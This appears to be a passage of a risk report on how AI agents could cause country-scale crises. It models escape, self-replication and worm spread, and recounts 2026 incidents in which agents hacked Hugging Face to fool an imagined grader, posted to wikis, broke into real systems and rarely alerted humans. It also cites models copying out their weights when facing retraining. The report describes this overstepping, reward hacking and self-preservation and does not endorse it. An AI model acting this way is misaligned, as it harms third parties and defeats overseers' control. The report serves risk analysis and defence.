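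People give AI agents most of their access. Stix and colleagues divide access into where an agent works and for what purpose, which tools it can reach, and which of those it has permission to use. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. That state need not lead to harm until there is a catalyst, such as a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction. Access can therefore build up over years of routine purchasing decisions, and a harmful objective may then appear within hours.

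The last condition can be met even if technicians eventually succeed. If they take eight days instead of two to restore a country's hospitals, that is slow enough for a country-scale crisis.

### Five routes to a crisis

The table applies the conditions to five routes. It marks a condition that a route depends on as "already met" if it holds today, and as "needed" if nobody has yet shown that it holds at the scale of a national crisis.

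| Route | Competent agents | A copy nobody stops | Harmful objective | Means to keep running | Access | Slow response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal or state directs agents | Needed | Already met | Already met | Already met | Needed | Needed |
| A swarm escapes a laboratory | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Agents spread themselves | Needed | Already met | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
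| Agents help a person make a pathogen | Needed | Already met | Already met | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Correlated failure | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

People meet most of the conditions marked "already met." Criminals and hostile governments want to do harm, can pay for their own computers, and can download a model that its developer can't recall. The first column covers whether that model is good enough.

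A swarm that escapes a laboratory has the most to achieve. Its row lists a harmful objective as needed. That entry is the most debatable one in the row, because the July 2026 agents attacked Hugging Face unprompted, mostly to learn how a program graded their test. An agent that breaks into a hospital for a better grade can do as much damage as one that wants to hurt patients. But a single break-in may be enough to achieve the first agent's goal, and a national crisis requires agents that keep attacking services while people try to restore them, so "needed" is the safer entry.

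Self-spreading agents could cause a crisis without intending to harm anyone. Their copies use up computing power, and an owner may have to take a machine offline to remove them. If enough of those machines run a power company or a payment system, the spread alone would disrupt electricity or payments.

In the pathogen route, nobody has to keep the agents running once they have given the person the necessary help, and a disease can reach a country without access to any computer system. But somebody must still do the laboratory work, which is a large obstacle that the six conditions leave out.

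Agents could cause a correlated failure without being good at anything harmful, as long as they are good enough at ordinary work for most of a country's hospitals or banks to depend on the same product.

A slow response is the only condition that all five routes need. Faster repairs and hospitals that can work from paper records would help against the four routes that don't involve a disease, and quicker detection of outbreaks would help against the fifth. Ruling out any other condition would still leave at least one route open. For example, if agents were perfectly obedient, the swarm would not escape on its own initiative, but a criminal's instructions or a shared fault could still cause a crisis.

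The number of unmet conditions is a poor guide to which route is most likely. Correlated failure has only two, but it may take many years for most of a country's hospitals to depend on one agent with no fallback. The criminal gang route has three, but it could happen sooner because gangs are already trying every day.

For the cyber routes, access is harder to get in a pandemic-scale crisis than in a country-scale one, because the attackers must reach essential services in many countries or a supplier that all those countries use. The larger scale makes much less difference to the pathogen route, because a contagious disease crosses borders without further help from the agents.

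### A published failure analysis

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) applies a similar method to much worse outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence. It describes an AI that acts on its own by its capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence (how long its activity continues) and strategic competence (how well it anticipates and adapts to opposition). It also includes the weakness of the safeguards around the AI.

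They warn against using the properties as a checklist. Each pathway gets its own list:

- **An AI acting against its developers' intentions:** all five properties, how far its behaviour departs from what they intended, and weak safeguards.
- **Misuse:** capability, access, the severity of the user's harmful purpose, and weak safeguards.
- **Organisational failure:** capability, access, the organisation's own vulnerabilities, and weak safeguards.
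- **Competition:** capability, access, pressure to deploy quickly, and weak safeguards.

Separate lists avoid the mistake of multiplying factors that aren't all necessary. If risk were capability × autonomy × access and so on, a system with no autonomy would score zero, even if it gave a terrorist exactly the advice they needed. Multiplying all six columns of the table above would likewise give correlated failure a score of zero, because nobody involved intends harm.

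Weak safeguards appear on every list, which fits the finding that every route needs a slow response, although Sienicki and Sienicki also count failures to test or restrict an AI beforehand. They include capability and access in all four lists, while the table leaves each out of one. This difference is partly one of definition. A hospital's scheduling agent must be capable of scheduling, but it needs no skill at causing blackouts. The disagreement about pathogens is smaller still, because Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a harmful user may turn advice into action through means unrelated to the AI.

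The larger difference is that a pandemic-scale or country-scale crisis doesn't require the last failure in the sequence. In their example of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI, alignment, evaluation, containment, governance and intervention all fail, and then people must also fail to preserve or rebuild what matters. COVID-19 counts as a crisis of this kind even though most economies recovered from it. Someone who is confident that humanity would survive and rebuild has a good argument against expecting extinction, but not against expecting such a crisis.

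Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately give no weights or probabilities, which is honest because nobody has measured most of these quantities. As a result, a government can use their analysis to identify what to investigate, but not to decide which pathway to guard against first.

### What none of the routes needs

None of the five routes requires superintelligence. Sotala points out that a president with ordinary human intelligence could start a nuclear war, because access to the weapons matters more than brilliance. Sotala also distinguishes a "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough to dominate the world, from a "major" one, which is enough to cause at least ten million deaths. This report uses the same threshold for a pandemic-scale crisis, and reaching it takes far less than dominating the world would.

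A weaker AI might be the first to cause serious harm. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several AIs each expect a rival to grow stronger, so they act early despite poor odds and do great damage before people contain them. Unlike the five routes, this scenario assumes that AIs plan around their rivals. But it is still a reason not to assume that an AI would wait until it was sure to win.

None of the six conditions depends on whether the agents are conscious. A hijacked payment system stops working whether or not the agents inside it feel anything. The agents also do not need to be hostile, since a person can direct them to cause harm, or a fault can cause it without anyone intending it.

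The agents also don't need a shared plan. In a correlated failure they may never communicate, and self-spreading copies can each follow the same instruction separately. Harmful behaviour can also pass between agents that are already running. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models this as an epidemic in which one agent's session picks up a harmful fragment in text from another agent and may then pass it on. This can happen without any model files being copied or any agent recruiting the others. The agents also already run on computers their owners have paid for, so the behaviour can start spreading without first having to obtain computing power.

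A crisis also does not require self-improvement. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that neither recursive self-improvement nor accelerating progress is necessary or sufficient even for an existential catastrophe. A hacking model that a company improves through ordinary training can meet the competence condition just as well as an AI that redesigns itself.

None of this shows that today's agents could cause a crisis. It only removes some bad reasons for ruling one out.

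### When copies outnumber removals

For self-spreading agents, the means to keep running can be stated exactly. Let each copy create *b* new copies a day on average, and let people remove a fraction *d* of the copies each day. If both rates stay constant, a population that starts at N₀ will after *t* days be:

N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t)

The population grows if *b* is larger than *d* and shrinks if *b* is smaller. For the population to grow, each copy must set up more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it.

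Suppose *b* is 0.10, as it would be for an agent that makes one attempt every ten days, succeeds one time in five, and sets up five new copies with each success (0.2 × 5 ÷ 10 = 0.10). The next table starts with 1,000 copies and varies only the speed of removal. All the rates are invented.

| Removed per day (*d*) | How long a copy lasts on average | What happens to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | They double every 14 days and reach 1 million after 138 days |
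| 9% | 11 days | They double every 69 days and reach 1 million after almost two years |
| 10% | 10 days | The number stays the same |
| 12% | 8 days | They halve every 35 days, and 63 are left after 138 days |

Defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy at once. If they cut a copy's average life from 20 days to 8, the same population that would have reached a million copies in four and a half months almost dies out instead.

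The longer defenders wait to raise *d*, the longer the cleanup takes. Suppose that *d* starts at 5% and defenders later raise it to 20%, so that a copy lasts only five days. Every two days of waiting then add one day of cleanup. If they act on day 60, there are about 20,000 copies, and getting back down to 1,000 takes 30 days. If they wait until day 138, there are a million copies, and it takes 69 days.

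The equation ignores that growth slows as the agents run out of machines they can break into, and that defenders get better once they know what to look for. A million copies would also not be a crisis in itself, since the internet has kept working despite botnets with a combined 3 million devices. Growth helps the agents keep running, but to cause a crisis they would also need access to something important.

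If AI agents cooperate, the growth of their population could depend on its size. Crawley and Tanaka borrow this idea from biology in *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026). In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In some species, this benefit of living in a group creates a minimum size, below which a population dies out and above which it grows. AI agents could have a minimum size too, if they break into computers more successfully when they share discoveries.

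In an example by Crawley and Tanaka, a group of 16 agents has a 10% chance of success at each joint attempt to add members, but needs 20% to replace its losses, so it shrinks. Larger groups do better according to this formula:

chance of success = 1 − 0.9 × (N/16)^(−0.035)

The chance reaches 20% at about 463 agents, and any larger group grows, even though no single agent is more capable. A laboratory that tested 16 agents and saw the group shrink would wrongly conclude that the model was safe in groups of any size. OpenAI's published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, but the company has run about 10,000 at once on a famous mathematics problem.

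It is tempting to compare 463 with the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the number means little by itself. It depends heavily on the exponent, 0.035, which describes how much the agents gain from working together:

- **If the exponent is twice as large:** the threshold falls to about 86 agents.
- **If it is half as large:** the threshold rises to about 13,400.

Crawley and Tanaka also assume that a large group loses the same fraction of its members as a small one, and that targets never run out. A large group is surely easier to notice, which would raise the threshold or remove it. They say their model doesn't establish whether any current group of agents is near a threshold. But unlike the simpler equation, it gives evaluators a good reason to test larger groups.

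Growth can also be much faster than 10% a day. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how a harmful instruction might spread among 40,000 agents running the same software, OpenClaw, if each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. For the most resistant model in the projection, 40% of those contacts succeed, so each infected agent at first infects two more and the number infected triples each cycle. If people clean up 5% of the infected agents per cycle, the infection levels off with about 95% of all agents infected.

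Cleaning alone would stop this outbreak from growing only if people cleaned more than two-thirds of the infected agents per cycle. Even half, the projection's optimistic case, would not be enough. But in the projection, a cleaned agent can catch the same instruction again, as if nobody ever fixed the software. A fix that reached most of the agents would end the outbreak, so how fast it arrives matters more than how many agents people clean by hand.

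### Multiplying conditions and adding routes

Each route to a crisis needs several things to be true together, which lowers the probability of a crisis, but there are several routes, which raises it. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a disaster that needs all of several conditions can't be more likely than the least likely condition, and a disaster that can happen by any of several routes can't be less likely than the most likely route.

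With figures chosen only for illustration, suppose that a route needs five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

Now suppose that there are four such routes, also independent of each other. The chance that at least one of them leads to a crisis is:

1 − (1 − 0.03125)⁴ ≈ 12%

Each step of the calculation can mislead. Someone who wants a small answer can split a scenario into many conditions and set each probability slightly too low. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and points out that it also works in reverse, so someone who wants a large answer can list many routes and set each probability slightly too high. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds, but at 3% each that chance is about 26%. The routes may also overlap. A criminal who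 releases self-spreading agents fits two rows of the earlier table, and adding both rows would count that attack twice.

The least realistic assumption is that the conditions are independent, because the same causes affect many of them. A company that skimps on security is more likely to let agents escape and slower to notice when they do. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about safeguards, which can fail together because they share infrastructure, information or a mistaken assumption.

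To see how much this matters, suppose that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world each condition has an 80% chance, and in a careful one 20%. The average is still 50%, but the results change:

| | One route | At least one of four routes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is independent | 3% | 12% |
| Carelessness affects everything | 16% | 40% |
| All conditions hold together or fail together | 50% | 50% |

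The 16% is the average of 33% in a careless world (0.8⁵) and almost nothing in a careful one (0.2⁵). Dependence between conditions makes each route far more likely, but dependence between routes lowers the total, because the routes are all most likely in the same careless world. Four independent routes at 16% each would give a total of 51%, rather than the 40% here. In this example the increase is much larger than the reduction, so the overall risk more than triples.

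Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. A swarm that hijacks enough computers to keep itself running is easier to detect, which should make the response faster. An attack that closes every hospital in a country gets far more attention than one that closes three. Where this effect dominates, even a 3% estimate for a route would be too high.

A better estimate uses the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones have come true. For an escaped swarm, this means estimating how quickly people would react if the developer had failed to notice that its own agents were gone, rather than how quickly a typical company reacts to a break-in.

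## Whether agents attack without being told to

A swarm that escapes a laboratory can cause a national crisis only if its agents attack targets that nobody gave them. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and recorded reasoning on behalf of the research groups METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the months before the attack and the damage it did.

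### A test with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must use that weakness to break in and fetch a secret piece of text called a flag. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of them (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the discussion.

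From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Both models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

The agents were meant to be offline, but flaws in software they shared let them get online and exchange messages.

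### From a request for help to a break-in

The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents worked out on the first night how to produce the correct flag for any task. But a paper about the test had convinced them that an automated grader would check how they got the flag, so they attacked another company to get around that check. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

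Hundreds of agents tried to fool the imagined grader. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents searched Hugging Face for records of earlier tests.

On 10 July one of the agents found working Hugging Face passwords left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it got data out of a Hugging Face server. After another agent confirmed that the method worked, hundreds switched to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part in all.

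### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were after something else, since they could already produce the answers. They had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

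- **Learning about the grader or gaining access to it:** 97 agents.
- **Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts:** 89 agents.
- **Getting shared computers or passwords:** 66 agents.
- **Helping other agents:** 21 agents.

The grader was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully, so the exact shares are uncertain. But both motives involve wanting to pass a test, and no motive on the list involves wanting to hurt Hugging Face.

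The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for private data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first dropped it. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did.

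In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and some reported the problem to the message board instead. This is one of the most worrying findings, because a single warning from any of the 1,200 agents might have ended the attack, and a company can't count on some of its agents to report the others.

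### Nine days to make the connection

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents:

- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- **4–5 July:** The agents' heavy traffic crashed the software they shared. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, and made repairs.
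- **7 July:** The hacking tests resumed.
- **11–13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe.
- **19–20 July:** Agents attacked OpenAI's own computers and set off an alert. Staff then connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

Making the connection took nine days from the first break-in. It might have taken longer if the agents had left OpenAI's computers alone, because the alert was about those computers. Hugging Face had noticed the attack sooner and locked the agents out on 13 July, but most of them had already stopped. A large group had shut down at the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

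By then the agents had run commands on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets on Hugging Face's live site. They had also copied four private collections of code and some internal data. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first of these programs, they had administrator control of several groups of machines. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or its own customers' data.

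The break-in was serious for Hugging Face but nowhere near a national emergency. OpenAI's response is more relevant to larger crises than the damage is. OpenAI knew that its agents had hacked internal software and restarted the tests two days later. Its security managers didn't yet understand that agents were working together, although another team had seen them use a message board in May. An attack on a hospital network could do far more harm in nine days.

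### What the investigation left out

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their evidence comes from its last week. They couldn't question the research model that led the attack. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from cuts the report mentions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

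The investigators also admit that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their findings.

The basic counts are fairly reliable because the investigators had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board. Conclusions about the agents' reasoning are weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol read most of that reasoning for the investigators and made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

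The agreed questions also left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances. There is now some evidence from outside OpenAI about whether there is a wider pattern.

### German wikis and a code library

On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes (2026). Five weeks later, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been trading answers on a German wiki.

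The agents' task involved looking things up on the web. They were supposed to read websites without writing on them but found a way to post anyway, according to the researchers' report, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that some of the posts discussed how to impersonate the wiki's moderators.

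Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, later told Reuters that her group had found credible traces of agents on 23 more sites. "We have no idea how much is out there," she said. Most of the finds are small, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed all of them. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the German case only after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report about that incident. That may be a fair reason to leave it out of one report, but the omission also means the number of public cases depends heavily on what outsiders find.

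The May uploads to the RubyGems code library are closer to an attack. More than 500 malicious or junk packages forced the library to stop accepting new accounts. Existing packages were unharmed, according to OODA Loop's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*. In September, Von Arx and two colleagues blamed OpenAI's agents and called the uploads a "cyber-attack". The library's own update the same day called them a "spam-publishing campaign", according to the references in Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack*. If agents were responsible, they disrupted a service that many programmers use, but this case is much less certain than the other two.

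### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

The cause was quite different. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, they were online. The models used simple techniques, and each responded differently to signs that its target was real:

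- **Opus 4.7**, the oldest, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and carried on. It got into a database and reached several hundred rows of real data.
- **Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public code library, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.
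- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic sees the incidents mainly as a failure of the test setup and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This account is convincing for most of what happened, since a model told to attack everything in a simulation has little reason to spare a realistic target. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic says the model kept going because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

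It is encouraging that the newest model stopped, but it was only one run, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from it.

### Did the agents go rogue?

News reports quickly said that OpenAI's models "went rogue" (e.g. Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Cyber Daily instead wrote that the model was essentially "doing exactly what it was designed to do", since OpenAI had asked it to find and exploit weaknesses. On this view, people built hacking agents, removed their safeguards, gave them impossible tasks and failed to contain them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and management.

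The deflationary view is right that the agents' goal came from OpenAI. They were trying to pass a test it had given them, and better security would probably have stopped them. But OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised that they didn't have permission to. That makes them rogue agents, whatever their motive. It is harder to say whether Anthropic's models were rogue, at least before they realised that their targets were real.

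Agents also behaved this way outside hacking tests. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open. The agent tried to get online by breaking into the software it shared with other agents. The agents on the German wiki were looking up information. Both cases suggest that agents can break into systems or break rules when they get stuck on an ordinary task.

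OpenAI also found that training had rewarded such behaviour. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gained control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. As training went on in one of the runs behind the research model, agents became more likely to probe systems they weren't supposed to touch. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks, but says it is difficult to find them all when training on such a large scale.

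The most important reply to the deflationary view is that the harm doesn't depend on the agents' motive. Hugging Face had to replace its stolen passwords whether the agents wanted a better grade or revenge.

Motive does affect how long an attack lasts. The agents became less interested in Hugging Face partly because they found little that would help them fool the grader. The coordinator appears to have lost interest after other agents failed to find a link between Hugging Face's machines and the test.

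### How often agents break the rules

The measured rates vary enormously with the situation.

| Situation | How often agents overstepped |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of its hacking tests | 6 of 141,006 runs broke into real systems (0.004%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a deliberately weakened sandbox | 39% of scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in the same test | 3.3% of scenarios |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same test | 3.1% of scenarios |
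| OpenAI's agents on the message board as the attack grew | More than 90% joined |

A sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running software safely. The three sandbox figures come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) and measure how often a model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox. The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that companies can greatly reduce this behaviour when they work on it.

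OpenAI reports an even larger effect from its ordinary safeguards. In early experiments, agents given the instructions and tools from OpenAI's coding product broke into forbidden systems less than 1% as often as agents given the simpler test instructions. OpenAI also found that a second AI that checks risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the transcripts OpenAI tested it on. These results are good news for OpenAI's customers but less reassuring about open-weight models, because whoever runs one can leave the safeguards out.

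A low rate of unprompted attacks may also be less reassuring when many agents run at once. As a crude estimate, a hundredfold reduction in that rate would have turned 700 attackers into seven. Seven agents would have been much less capable as a group, but a single agent both found the exposed passwords and made the first break-in. Tests of one agent at a time may also miss how agents respond to each other. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, nearly every agent that came across it joined in.

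Another problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

The 3.1% violation rate can't simply be applied to real work, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them. All its violations would then come from the other 4%, and its violation rate when it didn't suspect a test would be 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78%. That is almost certainly far too high, because the 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, and considering that a scenario might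 be a test isn't the same as believing it.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's agents cheated because they knew they were taking a test. Mythos 5 attacked real systems after deciding the systems were fake. A model that treats everything as a test might therefore be more careful in some situations and more reckless in others.

### From cheating to mass harm

These incidents show that agents sometimes attack organisations that nobody told them to attack, in large numbers and knowing that they lack permission. At OpenAI, this behaviour arose from ordinary training and an ordinary goal, so it could happen again at any company that rewards agents for results without noticing how they got them.

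These incidents are much weaker evidence that agents would set out to cause mass harm. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get good grades, and some avoided damage that would have been easy to do. Anthropic's models didn't try to escape or copy themselves. In the UK AI Security Institute's earlier tests, no agent tried to copy itself without being told to, but those tests only covered models up to 2025. An agent trying to keep a country's electricity off for a week would be behaving very differently from any of these.

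Agents can still cause disruption by accident. On 4 July OpenAI's agents crashed the software they shared by using it too heavily. RubyGems had to close registration because it was receiving too many packages. A large group of agents searching a hospital's or power company's systems for answers might overload them in the same way, and might not stop when they detected the overload.

The investigation at OpenAI did not address whether agents would stop if cheating endangered people. A company could test this by giving a swarm an impossible task in a realistic copy of a hospital network, where the only way to cheat would be to shut down patient care. If most of the agents gave up, that would be real evidence that there is harm they won't do to complete a task. If they carried on as they did at Hugging Face, an escaped swarm could endanger people without having a harmful goal, if it gained access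 to a system that people's safety depends on.

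## Whether agents could spread and resist shutdown

OpenAI could shut down its agents in July 2026 because they ran on its own computers. If agents copied themselves to machines around the world, no single company could switch them off. People would have to find the copies and remove them one by one.

### What a lasting population needs

A population of agents that keeps itself going needs four things:

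- **Model files:** An agent can't copy itself without its weights. Those of an open-weight model are public, but an agent built on Claude or GPT would first have to steal them from the developer.
- **Machines:** Capable models usually need graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each in their data-centre versions.
- **Money or theft:** The agents must pay for machines or hijack them.
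- **Survival:** New copies must appear faster than people remove old ones.

In November 2024, METR published the first full analysis of this danger, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes. They treated agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat, and saw no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large population. Their case was mostly theoretical at the time, because no AI could yet complete every step.

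Since then AI has become much better at the separate steps. Its success rate in the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In RepliBench, a set of such tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of 20 kinds of task, but it never had to do them all in a row.

AI companies have relaxed their rules on self-replication, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 paper from Palisade Research. Anthropic's safety policy once made the ability to self-replicate a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved this ability to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

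Agents rarely try to copy themselves unprompted, but researchers have provoked attempts. In one experiment that Palisade cites, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. More simply, a person could start a population of agents by telling one to spread.

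### Four machines on three continents

In more than 1,000 trials, Palisade's researchers told an agent to break into a server, copy an AI model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy working.

In the most striking test, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, then Finland, then India. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended the test. Such a chain is therefore possible, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

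The next table gives the success rates for a single step. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Type | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |
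| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Refusals greatly reduce the success rate of some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. But refusals offer little protection, because anyone with an open-weight model's files can train them away.

Opus 4.5 hacked the server and took full control of it in all 37 runs, but it usually failed to get a copy of the model working there. Three months later, Opus 4.6 mostly solved that problem.

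The closed models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The 81% is therefore best read as a forecast of what open-weight models can do once they are as capable as Opus 4.6. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on this skill, as Epoch AI estimated for hacking in general, they would have reached that level in August or September 2026.

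The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw, and none had a firewall or any software to detect intruders. The agent knew which address to attack and could find the passwords it needed on the server. Every target also had enough free disk space and suitable GPUs, while few servers on the internet have such GPUs. Palisade thinks finding servers that are reachable, poorly protected and powerful enough is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

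### A worm on 33 machines

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how a worm that used an AI model spread across a whole network. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so a software fix that blocks those attacks stops them. This worm used an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine.

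The researchers built an isolated network that imitated a company's, with 33 machines including Linux and Windows servers and small connected devices. They released the worm on it 15 times and let it run for a week each time. The average results were:

- **Weaknesses found:** 31.3.
- **Machines under full control:** 23.1 (70%).
- **Machines running a new copy:** 20.4 (62%).

(The paper gives the share under full control as 73.8%, but that is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of weaknesses found.)

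Individual agents succeeded in only 44% of their attempts to take over a machine, and most of the failures were due to faulty code they wrote. The worm spread anyway because other copies tried again. It could also use public information to attack flaws discovered after the model's training ended, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws.

This makes an AI worm harder to stop with a single fix than older worms, but it also spreads far more slowly. Early internet worms could infect more than a tenth of all connected machines within hours, according to Rohlf's *AI Replication* (2024). Guan and colleagues' worm needed about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, because the model had to reason at length about each target. Faster chips and better models would shorten that time.

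The test network was also unusually vulnerable. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could use, and any machine could reach any other. There was no antivirus software, and nobody tried to remove the worm. Some choices made the test harder for the worm, such as giving it no means of hiding. It still sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on a machine, so the researchers kept the controls that contained it on a level it could not reach.

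The experiment tested less fully whether the worm could run on stolen computing power. The network had five machines labelled as GPU servers, but they contained no real GPUs during the main trials, so the worm used a pool of 30 GPUs outside the network, shared between the 15 trials. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm got its model running in 22 of 32 attempts, after the researchers had given it the administrator passwords. Breaking into machines and running the model on real GPUs each worked separately, but Guan and colleagues did not test them together.

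### The computing objection

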